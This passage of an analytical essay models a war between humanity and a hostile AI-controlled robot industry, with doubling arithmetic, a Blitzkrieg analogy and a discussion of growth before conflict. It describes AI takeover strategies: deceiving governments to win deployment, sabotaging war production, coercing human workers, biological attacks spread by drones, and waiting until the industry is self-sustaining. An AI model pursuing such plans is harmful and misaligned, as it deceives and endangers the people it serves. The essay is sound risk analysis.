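Humanity might not be able to trust the AI systems giving the instructions. In *AI 2027*, an AI with its own goals uses the race with China to persuade the American government to deploy it throughout the military and among policymakers. It performs very well on tests, and its opponents lose credibility. An AI running humanity's war production could send materials to the wrong plants or stop helping. If humanity lost a sixfold gain during the war, the robots would immediately be 2.6 doublings closer to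 catching up. Humanity could use older or less capable systems that it had more reason to trust, but they would probably raise output by less.

A hostile AI could also use human labour. In his debate with Cotra, Lee accepts that an AI could run a society by giving instructions to people wearing cameras and earpieces, at least a decade before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He doubts that people would put up with it. If the AI paid, deceived or forced enough of them to cooperate, it could start building an industry before it had robots able to replace them.

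### Short wars

Production matters less if the war ends quickly. If a side's accumulated weapons double every d, a war of length L increases its arsenal by

2^(L/d) − 1,

before losses. With yearly doubling, a six-week war adds about 8%, while a three-year war multiplies the arsenal eightfold. The weapons each side has at the start, and how well it uses them, largely decide the shorter war.

Germany's Blitzkrieg strategy depended on a short war. According to Harrison, Germany acquired about as many munitions between 1935 and 1939 as all its future opponents combined. It overran much of Europe without major military losses, even though its opponents together could eventually produce far more. When Germany failed to defeat the Soviet Union quickly in 1941–42, the war became a contest of production, which Germany could not win.

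In a war with a growing robot industry, humanity would be in Germany's position. It would start with the larger arsenal but eventually fall behind in production, so it would have a reason to attack early, while the robot industry would benefit from delay. Germany's failure shows the risk of relying on a quick victory, but the comparison is imperfect because Germany attacked a much larger economy than a 1% robot base.

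An AI might also try to win a short war without a large arsenal. *AI 2027* describes a biological attack following a rapid build-up of robots, and *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes an attack with several biological agents, spread partly by drones. Such an attack would not require the robots to outproduce humanity. However, Cotra argues that AI systems would probably need to be able to sustain themselves before they could cause complete human extinction. If so, the important date would be when the industry could sustain itself without people, which could come many doublings before the flow crossover.

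Better weapons could also make the number of weapons less important. Davidson and MacAskill argue that a country with twice its rival's economic output could have the equivalent of a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. If that applied to a robot industry that started at 1% and doubled yearly, the industry could have such a lead by year 11, when its output would be twice that of a human side at its tenfold ceiling. Its stockpile would not match the human side's for almost two more years. But an industry can double by building more of the same factories, and Binder's estimates assume no new technology. Twice the output would bring a large technological lead only if much of it went into research.

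### Growth before the war

An industry that people welcomed would avoid most of these problems. In *AI 2027*, the United States uses its most advanced AI to industrialise rapidly and build robots, and nobody blockades the industry or bombs it while it is small. The AI turns on humanity later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests that a hostile AI could move against people as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

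An industry that starts at 1% of humanity's original output and doubles yearly reaches 16% after four years of peace and 128% after seven. If humanity waited four years to attack, it would have to destroy sixteen times as much for the same effect as at the start. The industry would also have had time to replace imported parts with its own.

Competition between countries makes this kind of growth hard to prevent. Binder expects a two-year lead to give a fourfold advantage if the robot industry doubles every year, and the same lead would give a sixteenfold advantage if it doubled every six months. A government that delayed automation for safety could therefore fall far behind a rival that did not. Binder thinks that even if the United States and China agreed to stop, they would still have to keep every other country from obtaining the robots and AI systems.

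Robots would probably also be building more robots in many countries at once. Forethought expects most manufacturing to take place outside the United States after AI can do all cognitive work, even if American companies lead in AI, because most of the world's factories and manual workers are elsewhere. If the AI controlling the robots later turned hostile, governments would have to attack factories on their own territory, including some that their citizens depended on for food and power.

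Peace would also give AI systems time to learn work that nobody has fully written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, even with the machines and textbooks intact. An AI that turned hostile too soon could face the same problem. Cotra replies that companies would train AI systems on these jobs because automating them would be profitable, and that more capable systems could work out by experiment what was missing.
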